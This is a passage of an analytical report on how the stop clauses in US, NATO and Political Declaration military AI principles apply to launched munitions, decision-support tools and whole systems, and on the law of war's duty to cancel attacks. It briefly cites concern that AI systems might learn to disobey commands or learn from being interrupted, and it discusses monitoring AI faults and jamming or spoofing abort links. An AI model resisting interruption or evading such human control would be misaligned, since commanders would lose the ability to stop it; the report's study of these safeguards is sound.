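# What "disengage" and "deactivate" cover in military AI texts: launched munitions, decision support and whole systems

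## What do military AI texts promise about stopping a system?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out targets in sensor images, steer drones, plan strikes and manage supplies. Since 2020 the US Department of Defense, the NATO alliance and a US-led group of states have each agreed on principles for such systems. Each set includes a "stop clause", a sentence about being able to stop a system that misbehaves, usually with the verbs "disengage" and "deactivate". None of the texts defines either verb, so readers must infer what a state has promised from the rest of the wording and from how the equipment works.

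Suppose a commander is using an AI-enabled strike system against enemy rocket launchers, and a scout reports that the software has been marking grain lorries as launchers. One missile is already in the air, and two armed drones are circling a valley, waiting for a target. At headquarters, a planning tool that relies on the same image recognition is still proposing vehicles as targets. The commander says "stop it". The crew could take that as an order to divert the missile, call back the drones, shut down the planning tool, or ground the whole system in every unit until engineers have found the fault. Shutting down the planning tool would not stop the missile, and diverting the missile would leave the faulty software running everywhere else.

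### From activation to impact

What a crew can still stop depends on how far an attack has progressed. An armed force first tests a system, then fields it, which means giving it to units for real operations. Somebody in a unit activates it for a task. Sensors search an area, software or a person sorts what they detect, and either may select a target. The next step is the decision to fire. Soldiers call the use of a weapon against a particular target an engagement, and it runs from that decision through launch and flight to the effect. Until launch, a crew can stop an attack by doing nothing further. After launch, stopping it requires a signal to reach the munition or a rule built into it to take effect, so that it turns away, fails to detonate or blows itself up. Ending one munition's attack in this way is called an abort.

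A launched munition is a missile, bomb, torpedo or attack drone that has left its launcher but has not yet struck. Some keep a radio or wire link to an operator, who can correct the course or break off the attack. A fire-and-forget munition guides itself to the target with no further input, so the crew can take cover or fire again. In many designs, the crew also cannot call off the attack after launch. A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that circles an area before it dives on a target. The decision to attack may come after launch, sometimes an hour or more later.

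Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who picks the target. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, which a committee of outside experts drew up for the Pentagon in 2019, repeats the department's definition, under which a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. On an ordinary reading, it excludes a fire-and-forget missile when a person chose the target, although nobody steers the missile afterwards. It includes a loitering munition only if the drone chooses the target itself. The board also notes that some autonomous systems contain no AI.

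A decision-support system, such as the planning tool at headquarters, analyses data and offers people assessments, target nominations or plans. It does not fire weapons, and a person decides what to do with its output.

### The wording of the three clauses

Stop clauses usually appear under the heading "governability". Liivoja (2025) compared seven sets of military AI principles in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* and found governability as a separate principle in only three: those of the US Department of Defense, NATO and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

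The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, released in February 2020, lists five principles. Under the last, the department "will design and engineer AI capabilities" for their intended functions while "possessing" two abilities. One is to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the other is to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The Pentagon board's 2019 draft had referred to "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" because some members felt that an earlier version left too much to chance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*.

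NATO adopted its AI strategy in October 2021. Under its "Governability" principle, AI applications will allow for human-machine interaction, for the detection and avoidance of unintended consequences, and for "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems". Those steps apply "when such systems demonstrate unintended behaviour". NATO revised the strategy in 2024. Its public summary of the revision lists the six principles by name, including governability, but does not repeat or reword the clause, so the 2021 wording stands.

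Measure J of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, finalized in November 2023, covers stopping a system. Under it, states "should implement appropriate safeguards to mitigate risks of failures in military AI capabilities", including "the ability to respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems", when those systems "demonstrate unintended behavior". These quotations come from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's copy of the final text.

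The first version of the Declaration, from February 2023, was firmer than the version issued nine months later. It called for the "ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems", according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. Official summaries stayed close to that earlier wording. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a commentary co-written by Steene, who had helped develop the text, quotes a description in which high-consequence applications "are capable of being deactivated", a stronger commitment than measure J contains.

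| | U.S. Department of Defense, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | Political Declaration, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | the department, in design and engineering | NATO and its members, over the whole life cycle | endorsing states, through safeguards |
| What they can stop | "deployed systems" | "systems" | "deployed systems" |
| Trigger | unintended behaviour | unintended behaviour | unintended behaviour |
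| What they can do | disengage or deactivate | take steps, "such as" these two | respond, "for example" by these two |
| Strength | "will design and engineer" | "will allow for" | "should implement appropriate safeguards" |

### Who acts, on what, and how firmly

All three clauses address institutions and give no task to the commander with the grain lorries or to the crew. The American sentence is also ambiguous about who holds the ability. In the board's draft, the AI systems were to possess it. In the adopted version, the subject of the sentence is the department, so "possessing" can refer to the department or to the capability. If the capability must possess the ability, engineers have to build a switch into the product, but if the department must, a telephone call to every unit that has the software might be enough. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* quotes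 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, telling reporters that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" such systems, which fits either reading. He attributed most of the changes between draft and final text to lawyers making the language appropriate for the department, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020).

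The verbs are ambiguous too. To a gunner, disengaging sounds like breaking off an attack, but to a pilot, disengaging the autopilot means no longer using it while the aircraft flies on. In the gunner's sense, the American clause applies to the missile and the drones. In the pilot's sense, a crew has disengaged the recognition software once they stop relying on it and look at the images themselves, whatever the missile does next. "Deactivate" is clearer, since it means that a system or one of its functions stops operating, but the clause joins the verbs with "or", so either one is enough. The list of definitions at the back of the Defense Innovation Board's document includes neither word.

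NATO's text and the Declaration allow a wider range of responses, because they introduce disengagement and deactivation with "such as" and "for example". A NATO member could respond to the lorry reports by having a second analyst check every nomination from the planning tool. That would count as taking a step, even though nothing was switched off.

The ability must apply to a "system", and the board's members used "AI systems" broadly, for anything that may have an AI component within an overall system or a "system of systems". By that usage, both the whole strike system in the example and the planning tool on its own are systems. It is much harder to tell whether the missile is a system in its own right or a part that has already left one, especially if it carries no AI. "Deployed" is also ambiguous, because it can mean released for use, as with software, or sent somewhere, as with a military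 unit.

The Declaration has the weakest wording of the three. It uses "should" where the others use "will", and it refers only to "appropriate" safeguards. It gives the ability to respond as one example of a safeguard, and stopping the system as one example of a response. Steene and Jenks explain "appropriate" as a sliding scale, with stringent safeguards for serious potential consequences and less stringent ones for undesirable but minor consequences. This is sensible for a measure that covers payroll software as well as weapons, but it leaves each state to decide how much a given system needs.

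The "will" in the American clause is firmer, but it applies to a limited requirement. The board considered a stricter rule and rejected it. In a footnote, its members wrote that it was worth discussing whether the department should design AI systems that people can disable completely. But they noted that the department already had non-AI systems that it "cannot turn off or call back after a certain point", and that a higher bar for AI could constrain the department. They acknowledged that worries about AI systems learning to disobey commands were "not unreasonable", and said they had framed the principle as they did to balance these concerns.

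All three clauses promise the ability to stop a system, but not that anyone will use it. Suppose the two drones have a working recall button, and the commander hears about the lorries but lets the drones carry on while waiting ten minutes for a second report. The state has still kept its stop clause. Any duty to press the button has to come from another source, such as standing orders, the law of war, or the department's separate principle that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The board had gone a little further in its explanatory text, writing that where deploying a system to its full extent may lead to unintended harmful outcomes, "DoD should not use that system". The department did not carry that sentence into the principle.

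The ability to stop a system is still worth having. A commander cannot obey an order to recall a drone that has no receiver, and someone has to decide whether to include one years before the order comes. Software that keeps learning in use poses a further difficulty, because it may learn something unwanted from being interrupted. The board called it "no easy task" to interrupt such systems safely. It cited research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, as evidence that a program can still learn to behave optimally when operators interrupt it.

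### Unintended behaviour

Each clause applies only if a system behaves in a way that its designers or users did not intend and "demonstrates" this, so that somebody or something can notice.

It is hard to notice when a system is going wrong. Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) took the board's original wording to call for military AI that diagnoses its own faults, and judged that this needed more awareness of self and surroundings than any AI then had. Milo Medin, a board member from Google, suggested simpler safeguards. Conventional software with fixed if-then rules could monitor the more sophisticated and less predictable AI, or a hardware cut-out could make certain actions physically impossible. The outlet compared this to the interrupter gear on old fighter aircraft, which kept the machine gun from firing while a propeller blade was in the way. Steene and Jenks give a modern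 example, the automatic monitoring and self-destruct systems on space-launch rockets, which react faster than people monitoring by hand. Such devices work when engineers can specify the fault in advance, such as a rocket leaving its corridor or a gun about to hit its own propeller. A lorry that the software mistakes for a launcher breaks no rule that a simple monitor could check, and to catch the error the monitor would need to recognise vehicles better than the system it is monitoring. In the example, a person on the ground notices the mistake, but the clauses do not settle whether a state must have a way for such a report to reach the people who can act on it.

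The U.S. Department of Defense ties the clause to a capability's "intended functions", and its reliability principle requires "explicit, well-defined uses", so the natural way to judge whether behaviour is unintended is by what the system was for. Some cases remain unclear. Suppose the department accepted recognition software that was known from testing to mislabel one vehicle in twenty. Every grain lorry on the list is a mistake that nobody wanted, yet the software as a whole is performing as its testers said it would. A strict reader would find unintended behaviour only when errors exceeded the accepted rate, while a more generous reader would find it in each wrong label. The generous reading fits the purpose of the clause better, but a department that wanted to keep using the system could defend the strict one.

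The clauses provide for stopping a system only when it shows unintended behaviour, so they don't cover a system that works as designed on a bad order. Suppose instead that the software recognises every vehicle correctly, but an officer misreads a map and tells the drones to attack a column of lorries carrying refugees. The drones then behave exactly as the designers built them to and as the user asked. The first half of each clause is broader, since it covers "unintended consequences", which would include the refugees' deaths, but it pairs them with the verbs "detect and avoid", not with disengaging or deactivating. Avoiding a consequence sometimes requires stopping the system, and NATO's open-ended "steps" could have allowed for that, but those steps also depend on unintended behaviour. A state could therefore build a switch for malfunctions only and satisfy the stopping half of its clause.

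The trigger also does not match what the law forbids. Steene and Jenks write that unintended consequences may follow from lawful conduct. Liivoja's example is an AI system that tends to cause friendly fire. No rule of international humanitarian law (the law of war) protects soldiers from their own side, yet such a system would clearly fail on governability. The refugee column is the reverse case, in which the system does what people intended and the attack may still be unlawful. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, warns against uncritically adopting phrases such as "unintended engagements", since they may not match the standards that the law of war already sets. This matters in practice because an officer who checks only for misbehavior by the system may never consider whether the attack is lawful.

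### What non-binding principles can do

None of the three texts creates a legal obligation between states. Liivoja describes all the sets he compared, whether called ethical, guiding or responsible, as "legally non-binding guidance".

The Secretary of Defense adopted the American principles as department policy on the recommendation of an advisory board, and a later secretary could change them. The release is now in a historical collection on the department's website, under a notice that some of the information may be outdated. The notice doesn't revoke the principles, but it is a reason to check current policy before relying on the text.

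NATO's members "commit to ensuring" that their AI applications accord with the principles, which they treat as a baseline for countries that may have principles of their own. The members add that the principles do not change existing national and international obligations. The Declaration is a political undertaking, and Steene and Jenks stress that it neither alters existing legal duties nor adds new ones. It is firmer than measure J suggests in one respect, since the endorsing states say that they "will" implement the measures, make their commitment public and release appropriate information about how they are doing so. Thirty-two states had endorsed it when Vice President Harris announced the list on 1 November 2023, and roughly 60 had done so a year later.

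Such texts mostly affect work inside ministries, before anyone fires a weapon. A NATO (2020) analysis published the year before the strategy treats governability as a possible source of "specific design requirements", including the technical means to disengage or deactivate, which engineers then handle in design and testing. Such a requirement can go into a contract, and a tester can fail a drone that doesn't meet it. The Pentagon also made its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center the focal point for putting its principles into effect. In 2022 NATO set up a board to help put its own principles into practice, according to its *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* (2022), and the 2024 revision of the strategy says allied testing facilities should be able to determine whether an application complies.

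Lawyers may also use the principles to interpret older rules. Liivoja finds no specific rule of the law of war that corresponds to governability, but he thinks it could be tied to several, including the ban on weapons whose effects cannot be limited. A weapon that behaves unexpectedly and that nobody can deactivate could fall under that ban. Kgomosotho is warier, arguing that international law changes through the consent of states and that new vocabulary introduced without that consent risks creating a framework parallel to the established one.

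## Do the AI texts cover a missile that has already been fired?

One missile has already left its launcher when the scout's report about the grain lorries reaches the commander. On a wide reading of the stop clauses, that missile is a "system" or "deployed system", and the state should be able to stop it. On a narrow reading, the system is the equipment that fired the missile, including its sensors, software and launchers, and the missile is only ammunition. A state that reads its clause this way complies if it can prevent the next launch.

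### The case for each reading

American weapons policy gives the wide reading good support. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets rules for weapons that find or attack targets with some independence. It applies to weapon systems "including guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection", and its glossary lists homing missiles among the "semi-autonomous" weapon systems. So in American usage a munition can itself be a weapon system. The directive also reprints the governability principle and applies it to any AI in these weapons. The stop clause therefore seems to govern a missile with AI in its seeker, the sensor that finds the target.

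"Deployed" does not exclude a missile in flight either. A missile that the army has issued to its units is already a deployed system in the depot and on the launcher, and launching it does not obviously end that status. "Disengage", in the gunner's sense, also fits a missile in flight. Under the December 2020 edition of FM 3-01, the U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defence, an engagement lasts until the missile or its fragments strike, so until then there is still an engagement to break off.

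A practical argument also supports covering a missile in flight. People die when it arrives, so a clause that stopped applying at launch would end just when a commander most needed it. The problem would be worse for loitering munitions, which may not have a target until after launch.

The same two documents can also support the narrow reading. The U.S. Army's manual includes an order called "engage hold" for Patriot and THAAD, two air-defence systems that can fire automatically. The order prevents automatic engagement of a target "by the system", while missiles already in flight continue to intercept. Here "the system" means the battery, not the missiles it has fired. The U.S. Department of Defense directive refers to "the deployment and use of the AI capabilities in the weapon system". If deployment and use are separate steps, a system is deployed once it is in service, whether or not anyone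 has fired it. The directive's glossary applies only for the purposes of the directive, so its definitions cannot settle what NATO or the states behind the Declaration meant.

The history of the American clause probably counts for more than any of these phrases. The Pentagon's advisory board knew that the department had weapons it could not call back after a certain point, and it chose not to set a higher bar for AI. On the wide reading, the department nonetheless promised in 2020 to be able to stop every AI-guided missile in flight. Its 2023 directive then exempted fire-and-forget missiles from special approval by senior officials, which would be strange if it thought they breached its own principles. The board's footnote concerned weapons without AI and the department never adopted it, so a supporter of the wide reading can discount the footnote, but that does not explain the directive.

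A ministry could also agree that the missile is a deployed system but say that "system" here means the type of missile it bought, tested and issued. It could then deactivate the system by no longer launching missiles of that type, without needing to be able to stop one in flight. The clauses call for an ability to disengage or deactivate "systems", and do not extend that ability to every individual missile at every moment.

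### A shell, a fire-and-forget missile and a cruise missile

The wide reading has to exclude unguided artillery shells. A shell that travels 15 km at an average of 350 m/s is in the air for about 43 seconds, and it has no receiver and no means of steering. AI software may have chosen the target and calculated the aim, and the gun crew can stop using that software between rounds, but nobody can disengage a shell in flight. If the clause covered shells in flight, no army could comply with it while using AI to aim a gun. Supporters of the wide reading can accept this exception without weakening their case much, because an object with no sensor and no computer is hardly a system and shows no "behaviour" beyond falling.

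The fire-and-forget missile is the disputed case. Suppose the missile uses AI, in the form of a trained image recogniser, and after launch it locks on to a grain lorry that nobody meant to attack. On the wide reading, the army needs a way to stop it. The crew has no link to the missile, so the army does not comply unless engineers have built in a rule that ends the attack. On the narrow reading, the crew complies by not firing a second missile.

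In the scout's report, though, the error arose earlier, when the strike system's software labelled the lorry as a launcher. A missile with no AI on board may be flying exactly where people sent it. Such a missile shows no unintended behaviour, so the clause does not cover it even if it counts as a system. To include it, a reader has to argue that the missile is part of the larger strike system and that disengaging that system includes recalling its parts. The board uses "system" loosely enough to allow that argument, but its usage doesn't require it.

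The state can satisfy either reading with a cruise missile that has a data link. Later versions of the American Tomahawk, for example, carry a two-way satellite link that lets controllers send the missile to another target during its flight. The readings differ when the state buys its next missile. On the wide reading, it could not leave out the link to save money unless it put something else in its place, at least if the new missile had AI on board. On the narrow reading, the link is useful but optional.

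### What it takes to stop a missile in flight

Aborting a missile from outside requires a transmitter that can reach it and a receiver on the missile. This is difficult with a cruise missile flying low and far beyond the horizon, because the signal has to go through a satellite or an aircraft. Some missiles already depend on outside support in flight. The U.S. Army contrasts the Patriot, whose missile may need support from the ground radar while it flies, with the Stinger, a small fire-and-forget missile for use against aircraft. If a missile relies on the radar, the crew may be able to spoil the attack by withdrawing that support, but the unguided missile is still live and will come down somewhere.

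A person or device also has to notice the fault. A missile's position reports can show that it has left its planned route, but not that the vehicle at the end of the route is a lorry. To find that out, the operator needs pictures from the missile, or a drone or scout near the target. A scout would also need a quick way to contact the operator.

The person who notices that a missile should be stopped often lacks the authority to stop it. According to the U.S. Army's manual, a higher headquarters must authorize each air defense engagement under centralized control, while under decentralized control it monitors engagements and intervenes only by exception. A unit that has lost all contact with its headquarters fights on its own commander's responsibility, so an order from above to stop a missile could not reach it. The Army delegates the decision to fire at rockets and small drones to the lowest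 level, because there is no time to wait for permission from above. An army could delegate aborts in the same way and let more people stop a missile than may fire one. That would save time but cause more mistaken aborts.

Finally, the flight has to end safely. A missile can destroy itself in the air, which scatters fragments below. A controller can divert it to open ground, the sea or another target, if it has enough fuel and somebody has picked the spot. The fuze can also stay unarmed, so the missile strikes without exploding. This works much better for a small missile than for a large one. A 15 kg missile at 300 m/s has about 0.7 megajoules of kinetic energy, roughly the energy of 160 g of TNT. A one-tonne missile at 240 m/s has about 29 megajoules, or 7 kg of TNT, not counting the fuel still on board, and it leaves an unexploded warhead for somebody to clear.

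### The time that is left

Even with all the equipment in place, an abort works only if the flight lasts long enough. The condition is simple:

time to detect the fault + time to decide + time to transmit the command + time for the missile to act < distance left ÷ speed

The figures below are illustrative and compare a short-range missile with a cruise missile, each with a fault present from launch.

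| | Short-range missile | Cruise missile |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and speed | 9 km at 300 m/s | 1,200 km at 240 m/s |
| Time available | 30 seconds | 5,000 seconds, about 83 minutes |
| Detect | 15 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Decide | 10 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Transmit | 2 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Act | 5 seconds | 1 minute |
| Total | 32 seconds | 46 minutes |

The short-range missile hits the lorry two seconds before the abort would have taken effect, even though everyone involved acted quickly. The cruise missile's operators can act slowly, wait for a satellite, and still have 37 minutes left. A link on the short-range missile would therefore add cost and weight and seldom save anyone, unless the crew can shorten the detection time, for instance by watching the target through the missile's camera.

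The time available to stop a missile is shorter in practice, for two reasons. First, the abort must happen some way short of the target, because fragments or wreckage landing 100 m from the lorry may still kill the driver. If the abort must be complete 1.5 km out, the short-range missile loses another five seconds. Second, an operator can respond only after the fault appears. Suppose the cruise missile navigates by satellite for almost the whole route and switches on an AI seeker 10 km from the target. If the seeker then picks the wrong building, about 42 seconds remain, and the previous 82 minutes were no help. The long flight allows time to correct a bad target list or map reference, or to respond to a change on the ground. It does little about a recognition error at the very end, which is the error the stop clauses are meant to address in a missile whose only AI is in the seeker.

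Being able to stop a missile also matters more when its flight is long. A lorry driving at 20 m/s covers 600 m during the short-range missile's flight and 100 km during the cruise missile's. What a commander knew at launch is therefore a far better guide to the scene at impact for the short-range missile. This is a decent engineering argument for putting links on long-range missiles and leaving them off short-range ones, whatever the clauses require.

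A missile can be programmed to check its own position or clock and end the attack by itself. Deciding then takes almost no time and transmitting takes none, which leaves only the time for detection and action. On a 30-second flight, this is probably the only kind of abort that will work reliably. But the missile can check only for conditions its designers thought of, with the sensors it has.

### Cease engagement and hold fire

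Air-defence crews have dealt with missiles in flight for decades, and their orders are more exact than the AI texts. The U.S. Army distinguishes two orders in its 2020 manual. "Cease engagement", also called "cease fire", stops the firing sequence against one target, but "missiles already in flight are permitted to continue to intercept". "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing, and "missiles already in flight must be prevented from intercepting" if technically possible.

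The orders treat a missile in flight differently because they serve different purposes. Commanders normally order cease fire to keep two units from attacking the same aircraft. The aircraft is still hostile, so there is no reason to waste a missile already on its way. They order hold fire mainly to protect friendly aircraft and avoid hitting neutral ones, so a missile already in flight is the danger. If a battery is firing two missiles at a set interval and the order to cease engagement comes between them, the first flies on and the second stays in its launcher. Under hold fire, the crew also tries to stop the first.

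The word "disengage" in the AI clauses is hard to interpret in these terms. It sounds most like "cease engagement", which lets a missile in flight continue, but the case of the grain lorries calls for "hold fire". The Army's own usage is not quite consistent, since an engagement lasts until impact, yet a missile flies on after an order to "cease" the engagement. A state that wanted the narrow reading of "disengage" could cite "cease engagement" as evidence that soldiers end engagements without stopping missiles. Its critics could answer that "hold fire", in the same manual, applies to missiles in flight and is meant for cases of mistaken identity.

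Because of the phrase "if technically possible", hold fire obliges a crew to use whatever means it has of stopping the missile, but does not oblige anyone to build such means. Even a crew with a perfect hold-fire drill can't stop a Stinger after launch. The stop clauses promise that the ability will exist, but not that anyone will use it. According to the manual, some types of air-defence unit cannot use all of the orders. The manual covers only defence against aircraft, missiles and drones, so a unit that fires missiles at ground vehicles would need its own equivalent.

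These are the 2020 definitions, and the Army credits both to JP 3-01, a manual that all the American services share. The U.S. Army (2025) has since issued a new edition of FM 3-01, dated August 2025, and the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* refers to a new version of JP 3-01 dated 6 April 2023. A lawyer or planner who needs the exact wording of either order should take it from the newer editions.

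### The directive's rule for ending an engagement

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has a stopping rule separate from the governability principle it reprints. The directive requires testing, training and doctrine that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will, among other things, complete its engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, "the systems will terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing. The rule applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

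If a commander allows ten minutes for a strike inside a box five kilometres wide, a missile that has found no target when the time is up, or that is about to leave the box, must break off or request operator input. This instruction is much clearer than one about "unintended behaviour". Clocks and navigation units can measure both limits without human monitoring, and a tester can check the result by removing the target and watching what the missile does. A missile without a link cannot request input, so it has to break off, and its engineers can arrange that with a timer that sets off a self-destruct charge. They might even argue that a rocket motor that burns out after a few kilometres is enough, although a missile that falls to earth with a live warhead has ended its engagement only nominally.

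The rule would not protect the driver of the grain lorry. If the missile hits the lorry inside the box in the third minute, it has completed its engagement within the time and area set for it. The directive also mentions "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", and one could argue that the kind of target is such a constraint. But a missile that misclassifies the lorry as a launcher would not detect that it was violating that constraint.

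The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) makes human intervention part of the definition of only one class of weapon, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, which lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs. For other weapons, the termination rule is satisfied if the machine ends the attack by itself. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the directive with a summary that could suggest a broader rule, since it mentions "requirements that humans be able to intervene" when weapons begin to act in unintended ways. A second editor had not yet checked that summary. The reprinted governability principle comes closest to a general requirement, but it again leaves unclear what counts as a deployed system.

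The U.S. Department of Defense counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Fire-and-forget missiles, including those that lock on to a target only after launch, qualify if the crew uses tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. The directive calls the area the seeker can detect targets in at that moment its "acquisition basket". The crew therefore controls these weapons almost entirely before launch, by choosing where to aim and when to fire. A lorry could still drive into the basket afterwards, even if the crew followed every procedure.

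The classification affects who checks that a weapon follows the termination rule. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, and at the first stage those officials must verify that the design follows the rule. Semi-autonomous weapons must also follow it, but they skip the senior review, so ordinary testers and programme managers check them instead. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the rule itself.

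The directive's definitions are also the best evidence of how the department understands its own stop clause. They include a human power to interrupt for one class of weapon, but not for the class that contains fire-and-forget missiles. The narrow reading is therefore very likely the right one for the United States when a missile has no link. The directive is American policy, and other states could interpret the Declaration differently, but they would then be committing themselves to rebuilding or retiring some common weapons.

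### When an abort does harm

Aborting a missile can still cause harm. If a missile defending a city destroys itself overhead, its fragments fall on the city. If a controller diverts a cruise missile to an empty hillside, somebody must know that the hillside is empty, and the map may not show newer houses. An abort can also lead to deaths when the missile was aimed at the right target. If a crew calls off an interceptor because of a false report of a friendly aircraft, the bomber or rocket it was meant to stop is free to reach its target. A real rocket launcher that survives because of an abort can fire again.

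An abort device can also destroy missiles by mistake. Suppose an army fires 1,000 missiles, ten of them are heading for something they should not hit, and the device prevents five of those wrongful strikes. If it also goes off by mistake in one missile out of 200, the army loses about five of the 990 good missiles. Most people would accept that tradeoff when the missiles are aimed at vehicles on a road with civilian traffic. They might refuse it when the missiles are interceptors and each loss lets a warhead through. The U.S. Department of Defense acknowledges this kind of tradeoff in its definition of failure. It aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission, and it expressly rejects minimizing risk by never engaging.

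An enemy can attack a missile's communication link. The department lists jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and cyber-attacks among the causes of failure. It requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity that match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by outsiders. An enemy who can forge an abort command has an easy defence against every missile of that type. If the link also allows retargeting, the enemy could do far worse by sending the missile to a place they choose. A receiver that accepts only a self-destruct command limits the damage to the missile and whatever lies beneath it. That is a reason to keep the link simple on a weapon that doesn't need to change targets. Signals can also reveal the position of the missile or of whoever is communicating with it.

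Designers must decide what a missile does when jamming cuts off its signal. If it ends its flight, the enemy can stop it with a jammer. If it flies on, the operators can't stop it where the enemy is jamming, which is often where the fighting is. The problem is worse for loitering munitions, which may depend on the link for the attack decision itself. For missiles, encrypting and authenticating commands makes forgery much harder but doesn't prevent jamming. Each check also takes time, which is usually acceptable for a cruise missile but not for a missile with 30 seconds to fly.

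## Does the law of war require an attack to be called off after launch?

The stop clauses are political promises, but the law of war has an older, binding rule about calling off attacks. It is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies to wars between states that have joined it. Under Article 57(2)(b), "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

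A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object can therefore gain and lose that status. If soldiers requisition a civilian lorry to reach the front, it is a military objective while they use it and becomes a civilian object again afterwards, possibly while a missile is on its way.

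The word "apparent" limits the rule. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, Brazil proposed "if they perceive" instead of "if it becomes apparent", and later explained that it understood "apparent" to mean becoming aware or realising. On that reading, the duty begins when somebody involved in the attack knows that something is wrong, so a crew that never finds out because it never checked has not broken this rule. It may well have broken a different part of Article 57, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target.

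### Who has to act

The verification rule applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Article 57(2)(b) does not specify whom it binds, so it most naturally covers anyone who can stop the attack, including a pilot or a missile controller. Critics objected that each pilot would then have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage individually, which would make coordinated operations impossible. The usual answer is that pilots do not have to redo the calculation, but must stop once the attack is plainly illegal.

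Some states tried to limit who has these duties. Switzerland at first accepted the duties in this part of Article 57 only for commanders at battalion level or above, but later withdrew that reservation. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it stated that the duty to cancel applies to people with "the authority and the practical possibility" to do so.

Lawyers agree that the duty to call off an attack applies only when doing so is practically possible, but they disagree about whether it also depends on having the authority to do so. Suppose a missile's camera shows its controller a school bus where the launcher should be. The controller has an abort button, but standing orders reserve that decision for a headquarters that isn't answering. The British statement seems to excuse the controller. Other lawyers hold that anyone who knows the attack is unlawful and can stop it must do so,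 whatever their rank, because continuing would mean deliberately attacking civilians. That argument is hard to rebut in the case of the bus, but it is weaker when the target is a real launcher and the question is whether the civilian harm has become excessive, since headquarters may know more than the controller about the launcher's importance.

### States outside the Protocol

*Sources, Scope and Application of the Law on Legitimate Targets* names Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Somalia, Turkey and the United States among the states that have not joined the Protocol. For them, the question is whether the rule is also customary law, which arises from general practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it. Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law* lists it as Rule 19, which applies in both wars between states and civil wars. Under that rule, each party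 to a conflict, including armed groups, "must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack" if it discovers that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

Unlike the treaty, the customary rule does not mention special protection. This matters little for hospitals, which are not military objectives anyway, but could matter for a dam or a historic building that soldiers are using. The customary rule also requires parties to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack, while the treaty says without qualification that the attack "shall be cancelled or suspended".

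American practice supports the rule. During the Vietnam War, aircrews had instructions to bring their bombs home if they could not positively identify the target. A 1976 US Air Force pamphlet used the same words as Article 57(2)(b) before the Protocol was adopted. Today the Pentagon's Law of War Manual tells attackers to take feasible precautions to reduce the risk to civilians and to refrain from attacks in which the expected harm would be excessive.

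In July 2023 the Department of Defense updated the manual to describe a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives". The United States had long criticised a narrower presumption in Article 52(3) of the Protocol. In the case of the grain lorries, the commander's information indicated launchers until the scout reported. After the report it indicates otherwise, and under the new text a commander who is merely unsure can no longer rely on the software's label. The department describes the new material as guidance for "planning and conducting attacks", so a lawyer could argue that the presumption still applies while the missile is in the air, although the announcement does not address that case.

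American practice is less useful for showing how much the law requires. According to a commentary in Just Security, an online law journal, an earlier expansion of the manual's Section 5.11 discussed legally required precautions alongside others that US forces often take "over and above what the law requires". When an American controller diverts a missile, an outsider can't tell from the diversion alone whether the law required it or only a stricter policy did.

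The rule is also less detailed when the people at risk are at sea or in the air. Quéguiner notes in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that Article 57(4) requires only "all reasonable precautions" in sea and air operations, though he thinks customary law goes further. A crew that realises its interceptor is heading for an airliner must still try to stop the interceptor, because the airliner is not a lawful target under any version of the rules.

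### When an attack ends

Article 57(2)(b) does not mention launch or release, so whether it applies after launch depends largely on how long an "attack" lasts. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, acknowledges in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins and ends.

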